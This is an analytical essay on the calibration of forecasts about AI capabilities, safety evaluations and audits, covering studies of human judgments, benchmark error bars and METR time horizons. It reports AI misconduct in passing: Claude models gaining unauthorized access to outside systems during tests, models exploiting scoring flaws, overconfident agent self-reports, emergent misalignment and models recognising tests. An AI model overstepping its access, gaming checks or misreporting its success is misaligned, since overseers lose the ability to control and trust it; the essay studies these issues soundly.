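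A calibrated player's average loss can't exceed 0.693 in the long run. For example, someone whose 90% predictions come true 90% of the time will average 0.9 × 0.105 + 0.1 × 2.303, or about 0.33. Carlini's results page lists the other players' average loss on each of 28 tasks, and it was above 0.69 on all but two, the capital of France and a calculus problem. The average across all 28 tasks was 1.40, about twice the loss from answering 50% every time.

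This suggests that players were overconfident, but not necessarily that most of them were. Log-loss rises steeply as the probability given to the truth approaches zero, so a minority of very confident mistakes can raise the average considerably. If about 11% of answers had given the truth a 0.1% chance and the rest had given it 50%, the average would also have been about 1.4.

The choice of tasks may also have contributed to the poor results. Carlini invited players to send in questions that reveal surprising abilities or weaknesses in GPT-4. If the original tasks were chosen for the same reason, even calibrated people would have done badly, because sensible expectations fail on surprising tasks. All the tasks also tested the same model, so one mistaken idea about GPT-4 could have caused many of the misses.

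With those reservations, the game is evidence of overprecision on yes-or-no questions, meaning that players gave probabilities too close to 0% or 100%. The average losses don't show whether players expected too much or too little of GPT-4, so the game isn't evidence of overestimation.

### Generalizing from one answer

Nobody can test a model on everything, so evaluators try some tasks and guess how the model will do on the rest. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studied how people make these guesses. Participants estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question and could change their estimate. The survey collected 18,972 of these judgments, using questions from 79 tasks in two benchmarks.

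For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimates, but the changes they did make were fairly predictable. Vafa and colleagues trained a small language model on the survey answers to predict which pairs would change people's minds. Given one pair that did and one that didn't, the model distinguished them correctly 81% of the time. It also predicted that people would revise their estimates more often after seeing a wrong answer (46%) than after a right one (32%), as they had in the survey.

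These generalizations can be wrong because a model's abilities don't always go together the way a person's would. In one example, Llama-2 correctly tracked which positions three soccer players ended up in after several swaps. People who saw this became more confident that it would solve another puzzle of the same kind, with almost the same wording, but it failed.

The same problem can make a stronger model worse in practice. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. Suppose a user has 100 questions in each of the three subjects. The user sees that the weaker model is limited and gives it only the arithmetic questions, which it answers correctly. After watching the stronger model solve a hard problem, the user gives it all 300 questions, and it gets 100 wrong. If each wrong answer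 cancels the benefit of nine correct ones, the user is far better off with the weaker model.

The user in this example overestimates the stronger model. Vafa and colleagues tested whether this happens with real models by comparing eight models' answers with people's beliefs, as predicted by their trained model. A model scores higher when people are predicted to be confident in the answers it gets right and doubtful about the ones it gets wrong. Wrong answers count for more the surer a user needs to be before relying on the model. GPT-4 had the best score of the eight for users who need to be only 50% sure (0.569) but the worst for users who need to be 99% sure (0.379), slightly behind Alpaca (0.392), a much smaller model.

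Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence. The evidence for this is weaker than the argument from the calculus example. The gap between GPT-4 and Alpaca is small, and the estimates come from 500 sampled pairs of questions and predicted beliefs, not from what people said about each model.

The measure would favour weak models even if everyone were calibrated. Suppose a strong model gets 80% of questions right, a weak one gets 40% right, and a user can't tell which questions either will fail. If the user is calibrated, they will be 80% confident in the strong model on every question and 40% confident in the weak one. At the 99% level, the strong model would score about 0.22 and the weak one about 0.60, because the measure then depends almost entirely on how much the user doubted the wrong answers. But this user isn't overconfident about either model, and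 wouldn't rely on either for a job that required 99% confidence.

The scores do show that people find it hard to spot the questions a model will fail. At the 99% level, the scores for all eight models imply that people would give roughly a 60% chance of success to questions the model then got wrong. This poor discrimination can occur with or without overprecision.

### Trusting a fluent answer

Evaluators also have to judge answers that a model has already given. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people in the United States answers from three models, each with an explanation, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. People tended to overestimate the models' accuracy. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate.

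Steyvers and colleagues also calculated each model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers. They then rewrote the explanations to sound unsure when this confidence was low and sure when it was high. With the rewritten explanations, people made more accurate estimates and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Much of the original error therefore came from how the models expressed themselves. An auditor who reads a long, assured explanation from an AI system may make the same error, though this study can't establish that. Most participants knew little about the topics and relied on the explanation, whereas an auditor could check the answer. The questions were also hard. Steyvers and colleagues chose them to cover a wide range of model confidence, and the three models got only 50%, 55% and 63% of them right. Someone used to more reliable answers could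 reasonably have expected higher accuracy.

This study mainly shows overestimation, here of a model's accuracy instead of one's own. Like the older quizzes about absinthe, it can't separate overestimation from overprecision. To separate them, a researcher would need to check the answers people doubted. Overprecise people would be too sure those answers were wrong, whereas people who only trusted the model too much would not.

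### The developers who thought AI was saving them time

METR's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) tested predictions of how much time AI tools save experienced programmers. The researchers recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly chose whether to allow AI on each task.

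They also asked 34 economists and 54 machine learning experts to predict the result, and paid them more for accurate predictions.

| Source | Average effect of AI on time taken |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecasts before the tasks | 24% less |
| Developers' estimates after the study | 20% less |
| Economists' forecasts | 39% less |
| Machine learning experts' forecasts | 38% less |
| Measured effect | 19% more |

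The confidence interval for the measured effect was 2% to 39% more time, so all four groups were wrong about the direction as well as the size. Knowing more about AI in general didn't help, since the outside experts did worse than the developers.

Becker and colleagues asked for single figures rather than ranges, so the trial can't show overprecision. It does show that forecasters overestimated how useful the tools were. Half of the 54 machine learning experts predicted a saving of between 20% and 56%, and none predicted that AI would slow the developers down. An expert who gave the median forecast, a 33% saving, would have needed a range extending 52 percentage points towards a slowdown to include the actual result. Some experts might have given a range that wide if asked.

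The developers were wrong about AI's overall effect, but they had a fair idea of where it would be more useful. Their forecasts of how long individual tasks would take had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, and AI didn't slow them down on the tasks where they had expected it to help most.

After they had finished, the developers still believed that AI had saved them time. One likely reason is that they did each task only once, either with AI or without it, so they had to guess how long it would have taken the other way. Some also said that working with AI took less effort, which is easy to mistake for taking less time.

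The slowdown applies to a small group of developers working on large, mature projects they knew very well, with the tools of early 2025. METR tried to update the result with a larger experiment that began in August 2025, and reported its findings in February 2026 (METR, 2026). For ten returning developers, tasks took an estimated 18% less time when they could use AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more). For 47 new developers, the estimate was 4% less (15% less to 9% more).

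METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed had held back tasks for the same reason. The experiment therefore missed many of the people and tasks that AI helps most. The original developers' forecast of a 24% saving, which was wrong for early 2025, is well within the later interval for the returning group. An evaluator who took the first result as a lasting fact about AI tools would soon have been too pessimistic.

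People's own reports have become more optimistic as well. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent said that AI made them about three times as fast. Median estimates of how much more valuable it made their work were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR leans towards the view that knowing about the earlier trial made their estimates more realistic, though they may also have overcorrected or had different work to do.

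The survey didn't measure the actual effect, so we can't tell from it whether these answers are too high overall. METR looked closely at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could see the work of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain in value. More modest claims are easier to believe. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used a report that Anthropic's staff were adding eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024 to calculate that coding agents must have more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. The calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and others at METR disagree with it.

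### Asking the agent

Someone who delegates a task to an AI agent could ask the agent how likely it is to succeed. Several studies from 2026 scored such forecasts by agents, but did not score forecasts by the people using them. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked agents for a probability of success before, during and after a task. Some agents predicted a 77% success rate but succeeded 22% of the time. Forecasts made before the agents started tended to separate successes from failures better than reviews of the finished work did, though the difference wasn't always statistically significant. Agents were best calibrated when asked to look for bugs.

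*OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, reports a similar result for scores instead of yes-or-no outcomes. After each run, the same model read a log of the work and predicted the score on hidden tests, giving a median and an 80% interval. Although the instructions warned that results on the hidden tests could differ from those on the development tests, every model's forecasts were too high on average, by 13 to 40 points. This overestimation puts the centre of the range so far off that an 80% interval would need to be very wide to compensate.

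In *rTaste* (2026), agents designed small research experiments and estimated the probability of particular results. Four models' estimates were too high on average, but those of Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 were too low. So a supervisor can't correct an agent's forecast by subtracting a standard amount, and needs a record of that model's past forecasts on that kind of task.

The agents' inside knowledge also gave them no clear advantage. When the same model read only the original research paper and the experiment plans, its forecasts were about as accurate as those of the agent that had designed the experiments. The average forecast of six models that had read only those documents was more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.179 against the agents' 0.192.

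## How well do safety specialists foresee dangerous abilities and failures?

No published study has scored the ranges or probabilities that red-teamers or auditors give, so we don't know how well calibrated these evaluators are. Some predictions by other specialists are on record, and some auditors have explained in writing how sure they are of their conclusions.

METR publishes ranges for some of its measurements. According to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*, METR estimated that an early version of the model had a time horizon of at least 16 hours at 50% success, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. That range comes from a statistical calculation, and no later event will reveal the true figure, so nobody can check whether the range contains it.

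### Biology experts' forecasts

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the risk of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 killing more than 100,000 people. The full paper, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, gives the median expert's estimate as 0.3%. That estimate rose to 1.5% when experts assumed that language models had gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test.

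Most participants expected models to reach that level after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had already reached it by April 2025.

That is a large error, but someone whose median date was 2032 might still have thought there was a 15% chance of it happening in 2025.

The experts' figures implied a yearly risk of about 1.5% once a model had passed the test. But *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a later survey of 77 people in which the median estimate for a similar outbreak in 2028 was still 0.3%. The second group had a different mix of specialists and superforecasters, which may explain some of the gap. Participants may also have decided that the test mattered less than experts had assumed, or not known that a model had passed it. Asking people again is more reliable than using a forecast of how much they would change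 their minds.

The later survey also asked participants to predict the result of an experiment. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks related to reconstructing a virus. It randomly assigned them to work with the internet alone or with the internet and language models. The 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists predicted what share of each group would complete all three core tasks.

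| Median forecast | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 participants | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists made the worst predictions, even though they knew the most about this kind of work. There were so few of them that the differences between groups are uncertain, and none of Parry and colleagues' published comparisons was statistically significant at the 5% level. The virologists may have done worse because experts forget how hard their routine tasks are for a beginner, but the survey didn't test this.

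Specialists therefore underestimated AI on the troubleshooting test and overestimated it in the laboratory. Because the errors went in both directions, they are a better reason to widen forecast ranges than to shift them up or down. But these are only two results, and they measure different things, since a model can answer questions about laboratory work without being able to guide a novice through it.

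Parry and colleagues also collected forecasts at several percentiles and used a scoring rule to rank participants on 12 questions. The top 15 were ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts, with no virologists. They report these rankings but not hit rates, so we can't tell whether the specialists' ranges were too narrow.

After seeing the results and one another's forecasts, participants predicted what would happen if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026 with newer models. The median forecast for the group with language models was 7%, and the middle half of the forecasts ran from 6% to 7.5%. In a group of 77 people, the size the published percentages imply, five successes (6.5%) is the only result in that interval. Even if each novice had a 7% chance of succeeding, exactly five would succeed only about 18% of the time.

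The interval measures how closely the forecasters agreed, so it doesn't prove that any of them was overprecise. It would badly mislead a developer who used it as a range for the next result.

### OpenAI's risk levels

Participants in AI Digest's survey, who had predicted benchmark scores fairly well, also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its risk ratings by the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI, the median forecaster gave a 60% chance of a rise from low to medium for cybersecurity, 65% for the same rise in model autonomy, and only 30% for a rise from medium to high for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. All three rises happened. A fourth question, about persuasion, could not be resolved because OpenAI dropped the category.

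The 30% forecast is weak evidence of poor calibration, because three in ten events that a calibrated forecaster calls 30% likely should happen. If half of the events that a badly calibrated group calls 30% likely come true, one such event is only 1.7 times as likely for this group as for a calibrated one (50% against 30%). A longer record would be more useful. If a calibrated forecaster called 20 independent events 30% likely, ten or more would happen only about 5% of the time.

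The three answered questions are slightly more informative together. The median forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.26, marginally worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. The forecasts imply about a 12% chance of all three events happening if the events were independent. They were probably linked, because better models can raise several ratings at once, so 12% is likely too low.

Many participants argued that models would struggle to invent truly new threats, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. But a model could also meet OpenAI's definition of high risk by giving meaningful help to people with basic training, and Epoch AI thinks GPT-5.2 did. Someone who considers only one of two ways an event can happen will give it too low a probability, however carefully they think about that one.

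### A result that researchers didn't expect

Specialists can't give a sensible probability to a failure they haven't thought of. In early 2025, researchers found that training a language model to write insecure code could make it behave badly in unrelated conversations, an effect they called emergent misalignment. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) distinguish it from the effect of removing a model's safeguards. Models trained on insecure code usually still refused openly harmful requests but showed harmful attitudes in many other situations.

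Owain Evans, one of the researchers, told 80,000 Hours that the team ran "a little survey" to check whether other people would have predicted this. He said the team didn't reveal that it already had a surprising result, and that people didn't expect it. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* reports that experts also failed to predict the effect in a pre-registered survey, meaning one whose plan the researchers had recorded beforehand.

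The survey is good evidence that the result was surprising, but weak evidence of overprecision. An expert who thought there was a 10% chance of broad misbehaviour would not have expected it, and could still be well calibrated. A team is also more likely to run a survey like this when it has found something strange, so the survey can't show how often experts' expectations fail.

The survey may have made prediction too easy, because asking about a possible result brings it to the respondent's mind, whereas an auditor has to think of it unaided. Evans wasn't aware of any theoretical argument that would have predicted this kind of generalization. That fits Moore's explanation that people are overprecise because they don't account for ways of being wrong that they haven't thought of.

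A forecaster who had expected some misbehaviour would still have had trouble predicting how much. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that in the original results, the rate of misaligned answers was 20% on the selected questions but 6% on 48 pre-registered ones. A predicted range of 5% to 15% would have been right for the pre-registered questions but too low for the selected ones, so a forecast of a model's behaviour needs to specify which questions people will ask it.

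### A search that missed a failure

Anthropic's investigation of its own security incidents is a rare case of someone looking for failures, reporting what they found and later learning what they had missed. In July 2026, the company reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organisations' computer systems. The models were taking security tests that they were told were simulated, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet.

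Anthropic found the three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed Claude could have had internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that an AI agent helped select the transcripts and overlooked a set that should have been included. The company noticed the omission in August, while gathering transcripts for METR, and found a fourth incident in the overlooked set.

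The fourth incident wasn't in the first 141,000 transcripts, so reading them more carefully would not have uncovered it. An investigator could have calculated a very narrow, correct range for the number of incidents in those transcripts, but that range would not have applied to the other transcripts.

Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and used Claude to review the 9.2 million that the first stage flagged. This search found all four known incidents again and no others as serious. It is much stronger evidence than the first search, but finding the known incidents only partly tests the scan, because all four occurred in tests built by the same outside company. A scan that can recognise them might still miss a different kind of failure.

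### A best guess and confidence in it

Auditors have to draw conclusions even when their methods could miss something. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* argues that catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment is unlikely. The argument rests on smaller claims, which the report grades with phrases such as "somewhat unlikely" and "very unlikely".

Anthropic claims in the report that severe and widespread hidden misalignment is very unlikely. It cites four kinds of evidence and says that each makes the problem "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Several moderate pieces of evidence can justify a strong conclusion if they are independent. For example, two independent checks that miss a real problem 30% and 20% of the time would both miss it only 6% of the time. But if the same weakness defeats both checks, that figure could be as high as 20%. One such weakness, which Anthropic lists among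 the report's limitations, is that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

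These positions are consistent. Suppose an auditor is 90% sure that the risk is low before reading a developer's report. A good method might give a favourable result in 95% of cases where the risk is low and only 10% of cases where it is high. A favourable result would then raise the auditor's confidence to about 99%. If the method instead gave a favourable result in 60% of high-risk cases, the auditor's confidence would rise to only about 93%. The auditor would judge the risk to be low either way, but would be about six times as likely to be wrong with the weaker method.

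Doubts about the method also affect how large the risk is. Suppose the auditor's best guess is a 0.1% chance of catastrophe, but there is a 10% chance that the analysis is wrong and the real figure is 5%. The overall chance is then

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.59%,

which is nearly six times the best guess. When a risk is close to zero, it can't be much lower than expected but can easily be much higher, so an auditor who reports only the most likely figure makes the situation sound safer than it is.

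In an earlier evaluation, METR (2026) used 38 of its hardest software tasks to look for a quick upper limit on Claude Mythos 5's abilities, but did not find one. METR still thought the model was probably unable to fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks, based on the model's mistakes, trends in earlier models and information from Anthropic. That judgment may have been sensible, but the tests alone did not establish an upper limit.

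In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. "Plausible" could mean 10% or 60%, so nobody could score this judgment even after learning whether the models had crossed the threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, adds that researchers at METR and Anthropic remained very uncertain about how to interpret much of the evidence.

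We can't yet tell from METR's record whether it is well calibrated. METR also agreed with Anthropic's conclusions in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) and *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). It has now judged the risk low or very low in five reviews. No catastrophe followed, but if the true risk had been 5% each time and the cases were independent, there would still have been a 77% chance of no catastrophe. Auditors could build a useful record much sooner by also forecasting smaller events, such as whether anyone will find a serious new weakness within six months.

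### Incentives to sound sure or to hedge

Auditors may write something different from what they believe. Yaniv and Foster found that people prefer informative estimates, and a clear answer is useful to a developer deciding whether to release a model. Developers may also ask for judgments in ways that encourage reassuring answers.

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied heavily on a survey of 16 staff members. The key question was whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. METR pointed out that the lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Fifteen people who each thought the chance was 40% would have given the same answers as fifteen who thought it was 1%. The survey therefore couldn't establish that the risk was very low, even if every respondent was calibrated.

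METR doubted that the staff's survey answers were calibrated, partly because developers in its earlier trial had misjudged how much time AI saved them. It also thought the survey's wording might bias the answers downwards. Staff read in the survey that it was one of the main inputs for deciding whether the model had reached a higher danger level, and a heading above the key question referred to abilities "we don't expect to see".

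Anthropic contacted the five people who initially chose a higher answer to clarify what they meant. It reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR had no reason to think Anthropic pressed them hard, but noted that following up only on the worrying answers could bias the result. If some of those who answered "unlikely" had also misunderstood the question, nobody would have found out. METR recommended neutral wording and either an option for less than 1% or a space to enter any percentage.

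Outside auditors depend on developers for access. Anthropic had the right to veto both this review and the one by Jurkovic and colleagues, but redacted neither. Jurkovic and colleagues say they changed none of their conclusions during Anthropic's review. In the October assessment of how much AI was speeding up research, however, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, but outsiders can't easily check whether the redacted evidence justified METR's level of confidence.

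Auditors also have reasons to hedge. If missing a danger would hurt an auditor's reputation ten times as much as a false alarm, the auditor does best to raise the alarm whenever the chance of danger is above 1 in 11, or about 9%. A statement such as "we cannot rule this out" may then mean only that the auditor puts the chance above 9%. If losing a client would hurt more than missing a danger, the same auditor would stay quiet at much higher probabilities. Either way, the auditor's public position doesn't reveal how likely they think the danger is, so it can't be used to judge their calibration.

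Red-teamers may have more reason to search hard than to practise giving ranges, because a client can easily count the weaknesses they find but can't tell how well they estimated the number that remain.

Forecasters have difficulty guessing how companies' incentives will affect the results they report. In AI Digest's survey, some participants expected AI companies to avoid reporting high scores on the hacking benchmark Cybench because such scores would attract scrutiny. Companies reported them anyway, and Epoch AI thinks this mistaken expectation is one of the main reasons the median forecast was too low.

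## How much uncertainty does an evaluation result leave?

A red-teamer or auditor may never learn whether the range they gave was right. Other people can still compare it with the evidence behind it, because statistics gives the minimum uncertainty that a set of tests leaves. An evaluator who claims a narrower range than that needs other evidence to justify it.

### When a model passes every test

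Suppose a model passes 300 independent safety tests without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)^300. The usual upper bound is the failure rate at which that chance drops to 5%. For *n* tests it is

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*),

or roughly 3/*n* when *n* is above about 30. For 300 tests the bound is 1%. A model that fails 1% of the time would fail about 10,000 times in a million uses, so 300 clean tests are compatible with a lot of harm. A developer who wants to bring the bound down to one failure in a million needs about three million clean tests.

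A clean record is also weak evidence for one low failure rate over another. A model that fails once in 1,000 uses would pass all 300 tests 74% of the time, and one that fails once in 200 would do so 22% of the time. An auditor who concludes from these tests that the failure rate is almost certainly below 0.1% must be relying on other evidence, such as knowledge of similar models. Relying on other evidence can be reasonable, as when METR judged the risk from Anthropic's models to be low mainly because their abilities were limited.

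The bound assumes the tests are independent, which is often false in red-teaming. Suppose the 300 prompts are 30 ideas for an attack, each worded ten ways. If a model that resists one wording always resists the other nine, the red-teamer has in effect run only 30 tests, and the bound rises to 9.5%, or up to 95,000 failures in a million uses. Real rewordings usually fall between these extremes, since a small change of phrasing sometimes gets past a safeguard.

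### Error bars on benchmark scores

Scores between 0% and 100% need a different formula. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger set that its makers could have used. If a model gets a share *s* of *n* independent questions right, the standard error, which measures how far the score is likely to be from the model's average on that larger set, is

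standard error = √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*).

A score of 40% on 100 questions has a standard error of 4.9 percentage points. A 90% interval extends 1.645 standard errors each way, from about 32% to 48%. An evaluator who reports 35% to 45% as a 90% interval has actually given a 69% interval, and would need about 260 questions to justify the claim.

Many benchmarks contain groups of related questions, such as several about the same passage of text. Miller handles these with a clustered standard error, which adds a term for every pair of questions in the same group. If a model tends to get both questions in a pair right or both wrong, the standard error grows. In the extreme case, where the model always gets every question in a group right or every one wrong, each group counts as one question. Miller calculated the standard error with and without clustering for Anthropic models on three benchmarks.

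| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Standard error ignoring groups | Clustered standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 passages | 0.44 | 1.34 |
| MGSM (school mathematics in several languages) | 2,500 | 250 problems | 0.86 | 1.62 |
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 passages | 0.46 | 0.51 |

The correction barely changes the standard error for RACE-H but triples it for DROP, whose 9,622 questions provide about as much information as 1,030 independent ones. A 90% interval calculated without accounting for the groups in DROP would contain the true value only about 41% of the time, which is no better than the IT professionals did by intuition.

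Repeating a test averages out the randomness in the model's answers, but it doesn't reduce the error that comes from which questions are in the benchmark. In Miller's example, where the model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0% to 100% across questions, answering each question four times halves the variance, and unlimited repeats would still leave a third of the original variance.

*evalci* (2026), which describes software for calculating these error bars, reports that randomness in a model's answers can change its score between two runs by more than the reported gap between two different models. But comparing models by their separate error bars can exaggerate the doubt about which is better. If both models answered the same questions, many of the same ones were probably hard for both, and the evaluator should calculate the error of the gap from the differences between their scores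 on each question. If the two models' scores are equally variable and have a correlation of 0.5, Miller's formula implies that this halves the variance of the gap.

### From a small test to heavy use

Jones and colleagues forecast rare failures from each prompt's probability of producing the bad behaviour, rather than from a single pass or fail result. Small probabilities add up over many prompts. For example, if 300,000 prompts each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of drawing out a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 95%.

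One method for forecasting the most dangerous prompt in a large deployment takes the ten highest probabilities in the test and converts each one, *p*, to −log(−log *p*). Statistical theory suggests that, on this scale, the highest values rise in roughly a straight line with the logarithm of the number of prompts. The method fits a line to the ten points and extends it.

The method works fairly well, given how far it extrapolates. When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of 10 of the truth. This fell to 72% across all their misuse settings, which included tests of only 100 prompts. Forecasts that are too low are worse for safety than forecasts that are too high, and the method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method.

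Jones and colleagues did not attach ranges to their forecasts, which they list as future work, but their record suggests how wide the ranges should be. If the method gives 1 in 1,000 for the worst prompt, a range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 should contain the true value about 86% of the time under the better conditions, so a 90% interval needs to be wider. Across the misuse settings, the average error was a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72% figure, the remaining 28% were wrong by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. Most of the probabilities were tiny, however, and the average error was less than two percentage points.

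The forecasts were also tested on a choice a red-teamer might face between spending a fixed budget on many prompts from a cheap model and spending it on fewer from an expensive one. Following the forecasts led to the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that was better more often. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

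All of these results assume that users send the same kinds of prompts as the testers did. The simulated deployments were also at most 1,000 times as large as the tests, whereas popular models process billions of requests a day.

### How wide METR's intervals are

METR's time horizons, which measure the length of software tasks that models can complete, have some of the widest published intervals in AI evaluation. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, so the upper bound is more than 12 times the lower bound. The ratio is about 6.5 for the early version of Claude Mythos described earlier, which has an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours.

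METR (2026) explains where the width comes from. In March 2026 its test suite had about 230 tasks in about 80 families. For each model, METR fits the curve

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*),

where *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the 50% horizon and *β* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR then repeats the calculation many times, each time drawing a new random sample of families, then of tasks within them, then of attempts at each task. This handles related tasks properly. The choice of tasks often moves the result by a factor of two in either direction.

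The intervals leave out other sources of error. METR treats the human times as exact, but about 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length. When nobody has completed a task, METR uses a researcher's estimate, and the corresponding factor is four. METR also assumes the shape of the curve, and under that assumption better results can lower a model's horizon. When METR counted every attempt by Opus 4.6 at a task shorter than 15 minutes as a success, the model's horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Its actual failures on easy tasks had made the curve shallower, which moved the 50% point to longer tasks.

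*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) looks more closely at the human times. The table shows the effect of several defensible changes.

| Change to the analysis | Effect on 50% horizons | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Use a different curve | Up to 35% lower for recent models | METR |
| Correct for noise in human times | Perhaps 30% lower for leading models, but anywhere from 0% to 60% | METR |
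| Use only the unpublished tasks | 40% lower for Opus 4.6, little change for most models | METR |
| Take account of people's failed attempts | 28% to 47% higher | ErnestScribbler |

Most of METR's own alternatives stay inside its intervals, but those intervals already have to cover the choice of tasks and make no separate allowance for these errors. In ErnestScribbler's analysis, including random error in the human times widened the intervals by only 14%. An error that affected all the times in the same direction could change every horizon by a factor of 2.3. Such an error is plausible. METR says in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its human times are probably too long, because the people it hires know less about each task than someone who does similar work in their job.

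The trend is less uncertain than the individual figures. The doubling time for horizons changed by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis. Still, multiplying the horizon by the same factor may not always represent the same amount of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) refitted the data with a more flexible curve and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

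METR has tried to solve the problem with more and longer tasks. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger suite, and the new figures generally fell within the old intervals. This is only mildly encouraging because the two suites overlapped. By May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Its November update added tasks that take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Even so, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities they track in that update are getting harder to measure.

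Forecasters who predict a published measurement need to allow for its error too. Cotra, the researcher behind the blog Planned Obsolescence, forecast 24 hours for the end of 2026, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. The top of that 60% range is about 2.7 times the bottom. METR's 95% interval for the leading model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. If errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the top of the corresponding 60% interval is about 2.8 times the bottom. Measurement error alone could therefore account for the full width of the forecast range, leaving no room for uncertainty about the speed of AI progress. This comparison somewhat overstates the problem, because errors that affect all models equally cancel out when a forecaster extrapolates from one measurement to the next.

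### What sampling error leaves out

Adding questions to a test can shrink the error bar without correcting a mistake in how the evaluator runs it. Weak prompting or poor tools make a model look less capable than it is. METR therefore tries out different tools on a small set of tasks before the main test, and checks afterwards whether the limit on how much text the model could use was high enough. It also looks for runs in which the model passed by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, which makes a model look more capable than it is. An evaluator who suspects that a problem lowered the score should extend the error bar mainly upward, or mainly downward if the problem would have raised the score.

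A model may also do worse in real work than on tests. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met Epoch AI's standard for its own employees on real tasks from the organisation, although two of them led its benchmark index. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance was substantially lower when people judged the work as a whole than when it was scored automatically.

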